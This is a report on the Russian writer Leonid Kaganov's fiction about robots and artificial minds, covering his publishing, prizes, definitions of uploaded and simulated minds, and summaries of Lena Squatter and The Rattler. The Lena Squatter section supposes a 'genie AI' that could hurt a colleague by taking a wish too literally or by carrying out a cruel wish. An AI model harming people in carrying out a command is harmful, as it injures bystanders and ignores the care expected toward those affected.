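# Leonid Kaganov's stories about robots and artificial minds

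## Leonid Kaganov and how his stories are published

Leonid Kaganov is a Russian writer of science fiction and humour. He is best known for his short stories and comic sketches, but he also writes novels. He publishes on his own website and in printed books. He has also worked as a programmer. Some of his fiction is about artificial minds, such as robots, programs and people copied into machines.

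Kaganov's first book appeared just after the 1990s. In that decade, according to Гоганова, *Литературные премии по фантастике* (Goganova, *Literary Prizes for Science Fiction*), a guide from the Russian State Library, fantasy and alternative history took the place of space wars, the distant future and cyborgs, subjects she connects with the Cold War. But Sergei Lukyanenko's *False Mirrors*, a novel set largely in virtual reality, won a major convention's novel prize in 2000, so a newcomer interested in machines was in a minority but not alone. The 1990s also brought dozens of new publishing houses and dozens of new prizes, several of them with a category for a first book or a short story.

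### How the jokes work

*The Day of Xenia Preobrazhennaya*, a short piece on Kaganov's website dated Moscow, 18 July 2004, gives a fair idea of his comic method, although it features no machines. In it, Kaganov invents a saint's legend and then the public holiday that commemorates it.

Xenia lives with her parents in a wooden outbuilding beside an old castle. Her father, a medieval general, keeps bringing home armour, engravings and kitchenware, and the family considers the house tidy if they can cross it without stepping on something. When she is sixty-six, an angel wearing only feathers appears to her in a dream, blows his horn three times, tosses it away and cries, "Throw everything that has never been used for love out of the house!" She starts that night, and emptying the outbuilding takes three days. The family then starts on the castle, which turns out to belong to them and to be full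 of old towels, ski boots, magazines, cans of bolts and sacks of dried cranberries. Half a year later they are living in it. Xenia marries a Greek prince and dies at a hundred and thirty-two.

Kaganov takes one absurd rule and works out its consequences in detail. The jokes depend on his deadpan telling. Nobody in the tale remarks that a medieval general shouldn't own ski boots, that the angel is the first to follow his own order when he throws away his horn, or that clutter has kept the family in a shed next to its own castle for sixty-six years. The rules of the holiday then read like an official notice. People should discard whatever they haven't used in the past year for sex or for keeping the body healthy, starting with clothes and finishing by washing the floors, and must never give each other mugs or keychains with Xenia's portrait.

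The habit carries over easily into science fiction. For *Predator's Epos* («Эпос хищника», 2001) he took the theme of a short-story competition, a knight who sets out to save a princess from a dragon, and gave it to an alien scholar who compares human epics with those of other species and treats the tale as evidence about human morals. An outsider who reasons carefully from the wrong premises is a comic figure and one of the genre's standard ways of looking at people, and a robot or a program can fill that role as well as an alien can.

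### From the website to paper

Kaganov's publishing centres on his website, where he has made his earlier stories free to read, keeps a blog and answers readers' comments. Some pieces are also available there in English. The translator of *Xenia* signs as "crimeanelf" and links back to the Russian text. The translation reads like a volunteer's work. For example, the family replaces the outbuilding with a "beautiful gold field", which must mean a golf course, since Xenia spends her old age playing golf. The English version does not seem to have found many readers, as a counter at the foot of the page has stood at sixteen visits.

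Kaganov's first printed book was «Коммутация» (*Switching*, as in a telephone exchange), a collection of stories published by AST in Moscow. It is dated 2002 but probably went on sale a little earlier. In May 2002 it won the prize for a first book at the Interpresscon convention, which honours books from the previous calendar year. That September it won at the Star Bridge festival, which accepts only books first published after 1 September of the year before. If both followed their rules, *Switching* came out in the last four months of 2001.

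The St Petersburg publisher Amphora then published «Книга врак» (*The Book of Fibs*) in 2003. A further collection, «День академика Похеля» (*The Day of Academician Pokhel*), won a prize for 2004. Its title has the same form as *Xenia*'s, so he evidently liked the joke of a mock holiday. Гоганова lists a free online copy of this collection but no printed edition, which is unusual among that year's book prizes.

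Giving stories away made it awkward to ask readers to pay for books. When Kaganov finished the novel *Lena Squatter*, he wrote on his blog that its sales would decide whether he could support his family by writing novels full-time or would have to earn the money by programming. He asked anyone who planned to read it to buy the paper book instead of downloading it. Some readers took this badly, perhaps because they had read him for free for years and felt that the terms had changed. The novel still seems to have exceeded its publisher's low sales expectations.

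### Prizes and reputation

Kaganov won at least six prizes between 2002 and 2004.

| Year | Work | Prize | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | *Switching* | Start, for a first book | Science fiction fan clubs |
| 2002 | *Switching* | Star Bridge, first place for a first book | Everyone attending the festival |
| 2002 | *Switching* | Interpresscon, for a first book | Secret ballot of the convention |
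| 2004 | «Хомка» (*Khomka*) | Bronze Snail, short form | Boris Strugatsky |
| 2004 | *Khomka* | Interpresscon, short form | Secret ballot of the convention |
| 2004 | *The Day of Academician Pokhel* | *Mir Fantastiki* magazine, best Russian collection | The magazine's editors and writers |

The three prizes for *Switching* came from three different groups. The Aelita festival in Yekaterinburg gives the Start prize only to writers aged thirty-five or under; Lukyanenko won it in 1993. Star Bridge, held in Kharkiv, Ukraine, had given its prize for a first book to a novel in each of the three previous years. Kaganov won it with a book of short stories, ahead of a novel and a novella.

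*Khomka*, a story from *The Book of Fibs*, did something rarer. The Bronze Snail has a jury of one, Boris Strugatsky, who with his brother Arkady wrote the best-known science fiction of the Soviet period. Interpresscon puts a shortlist to a vote of everybody present. In the lists that Гоганова gives for 1993 to 2007, the two awards picked the same short story in the same year only three times, and *Khomka* was the last. It was also the only piece of fiction on which they agreed in 2004. (Strugatsky could hardly have matched the vote for best novel, which went to his own book, published under the name S. Vititsky.)

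Convention voters are a small group, and many of them know the authors. Their votes show that Kaganov was highly regarded within Russian science fiction less than three years after his first book, but they are very little evidence of how readers outside it saw him. Strugatsky's choice is harder to attribute to personal goodwill, though it still reflects one man's taste.

One Russian admirer, recommending Kaganov to English speakers, thought he was at his best in short stories written to a deadline and found his longer work watered down. All six of his prizes went to stories or story collections, but this is only limited support for that view, because three of the prizes were open only to short fiction or collections.

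### Robots, copies and simulations

An artificial mind is any mind that was made on purpose rather than born. The term covers some very different characters.

A robot is a machine with a body that acts in the world without a person steering each movement. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies because it finds its own way around furniture, but a remote-controlled toy car does not, however lifelike it looks. Robots in fiction usually have something people would call a mind, unlike most robots in daily use.

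An uploaded mind is a particular person's mind, copied or moved from the brain into a machine. Nobody has done this to a human being, but changing phones raises a similar problem. The new phone holds the same photographs, contacts and half-written messages as the old one, and both sets exist until the owner wipes the old phone. It hardly matters which phone is the original, but if a person's mind were duplicated this way, two people would remember the same childhood and could claim the same flat.

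A simulated mind exists only inside a computed world. An everyday example is a villager in a computer game who runs indoors when it rains. The villager and the rain are part of the same program, and both disappear when the player switches off the computer. Game villagers mostly follow simple scripts, but an author can make one as clever as the plot requires.

One character can be uploaded, simulated and a robot. "Uploaded" describes where a mind came from, "simulated" describes the world it lives in, and "robot" describes the body it acts with. For example, a dead man's copied mind might live in a simulated seaside town and later control a robot body.

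Agency is a separate matter. A satnav works out the route to a destination the driver has chosen. It would have agency in the fuller sense if it chose its own goals, for example by deciding that the driver should visit his mother and taking him there.

None of this settles whether a machine is conscious, meaning whether it has any experiences at all. If a chatbot writes that it has toothache, the enormous quantity of human writing it has learned from, some of it by people with toothache, is enough to explain the sentence without any pain. It is also possible to have experiences without showing any intelligence. A surgical patient whom drugs have paralysed but not put to sleep can lie still and feel the knife. People judge one another's consciousness mostly by behaviour too, but they also share the same kind of body and brain, and each knows from their own experience that such a brain comes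 with feelings. A robot that talks well doesn't provide that second kind of evidence.

A serious reply is that if feeling depends on how the parts of a brain work on one another, and a machine reproduces that working closely enough, then denying it feelings because of what it is made of looks like prejudice. This argument applies best to an uploaded mind, which is supposed to preserve the organisation of a real brain. It is much weaker for a program that only matches what people say. Sceptics answer that a simulated storm gets nobody wet, so a simulated brain may feel nothing. Defenders answer that when a computer adds numbers, the sum is real. They disagree about whether feeling is more like rain or arithmetic, and no test of intelligence will settle that.

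An author can largely settle whether a machine in a story has a mind by letting it narrate, because readers then have access to its thoughts. But they are accepting what the author has stipulated. When only the human characters speak for the machine, readers have to judge it from the outside, as they would a real one.

This report includes a Kaganov story if someone in it builds, copies or simulates a mind, and if the story's text or a signed account of it is available to read. Aliens, angels and ordinary machinery are not enough by themselves, so *Predator's Epos* and *Xenia* are excluded.

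## The stories, one by one, and how they were received

English-speaking readers have discussed the novel *Lena Squatter* and the stories *The Rattler* and *I'm Feeling Lucky*, but none of the three is confirmed to be about an artificial mind. The novel is the most likely to be, based on a single remark. The killer in *The Rattler* could be a machine or a living thing.

### *Lena Squatter*

*Lena Squatter and the Paragon of Vengeance* is about an unattractive and immoral woman who gets ahead in Moscow office politics by reasoning better than the people around her. Lena gives and takes bribes, gets people fired for talking back to her, and manipulates men, one of whom attempts suicide. Her tools include evolutionary psychology and Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet even if he probably doesn't exist. When she finds the perfect boyfriend, her plans backfire.

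That outline doesn't require a machine. The evidence that the novel has one is a comment in *Just out of curiosity, how much does a week of your time cost?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The commenter, who had seen the novel recommended but hadn't read it, was intrigued that it "has a genie AI".

A genie in this sense is a machine that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Like the satnav, it may be extremely clever about how to reach a goal, but its owner chooses the goal. It can do harm by taking a wish too literally. For example, if told to stop a colleague's complaints, it might hurt the colleague. It can also do harm by understanding a cruel wish perfectly and carrying it out, which would be the bigger worry if Lena were the owner. The commenter doesn't say who commands the genie, what anyone asks it for, or whether it feels anything.

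If the novel does have a genie, Kaganov was using a very old idea, since folk tales about badly worded wishes are older than science fiction. Sergeev and Sergeeva (2023) point out in *Искусственный интеллект и человек* (*Artificial Intelligence and Humans*) that science fiction had already touched on many of the problems that AI researchers raised between 2000 and 2020.

The reader who recommended the novel thought Kaganov had written a better rationalist hero than Eliezer Yudkowsky did in his Harry Potter fan fiction. That was high praise on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. The Russian admirer who found Kaganov's longer work watered down hadn't yet read *Lena Squatter*, so that complaint doesn't apply to it.

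The enthusiasm didn't lead to a translation. One commenter emailed Kaganov to express interest and got no answer. A Russian speaker in the same discussion had refused to translate the book, partly because it would take weeks of full-time work and partly because they thought Russians generally translate into English very badly.

### *The Rattler*

Alex Shvartsman, an experienced translator, translated *The Rattler* into English. His version appeared in the American magazine *Asimov's* in May 2024, according to his own list of that year's publications (2024), with the author's name given as Leo Kaganov.

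In the story, a powerful alien entity kills one random person every second. According to Short SF Reviews' *The Rattler by Leonid Kaganov* (2024), every attempt to overpower it has failed, and it has killed the people behind those attempts. Most of the survivors now try not to be noticed. They take comfort in the fact that the risk of being killed in any one year is only about 0.3%, and that at this rate the entity would need more than two hundred years to kill everybody.

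A yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to roughly one chance in five over eighty years. But in the real world about four babies are born and two people die every second, so one more death a second wouldn't stop the population from growing. Humanity could live with the Rattler indefinitely. This makes the survivors' passivity more believable, though it also makes it harder to excuse.

It is unclear whether anyone built the Rattler. A clock and a random-number generator could account for its ordinary killings. The reprisals take more intelligence, because it has to work out who was behind an attack, but they don't reveal where its goal came from. It could be a weapon following its makers' orders, or it could have chosen to kill, in which case it has agency in the fullest sense and much more of the blame. The term "alien entity" would fit either case, as well as an animal.

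The story may not depend on what the Rattler is made of. An afterword mentions a slightly hidden message of support for Ukraine, which Short SF Reviews connects with the theme of fighting oppression. On that reading, the Rattler resembles a violent regime. It can strike anyone, it deliberately strikes its opponents, and it lasts because each person's risk on a given day is small enough to live with. The moral focus is then on the people who keep quiet to stay safe.

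Short SF Reviews found the story gripping and unlike anything else. Readers of *Asimov's* made it a finalist for the magazine's Readers' Award. The artist UncleWind has since been turning it into a graphic novel in English and Russian, as Shvartsman (2026) reports in *The Digital Aesthete published in China*, a page of news from the translator's blog. The English edition comes in two versions, one for adults and one with less visible blood for readers over sixteen. Shvartsman calls the adaptation "fabulous", but he helped with its text.

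### *I'm Feeling Lucky*

*I'm Feeling Lucky*, which shares its name with a button on Google's search page, is a story about time travel. It appeared in English in the July 2021 issue of the magazine *Clarkesworld*. The hero comes from a world where people have learned to jump forward in time, and many do so hoping to arrive somewhere better, ready for them to enjoy. This premise alone doesn't make it a story about an artificial mind. Myra Naik, in *“I’m Feeling Lucky” by Leonid Kaganov*, liked the story enough to read it twice, first quickly for the plot and then slowly for the details.
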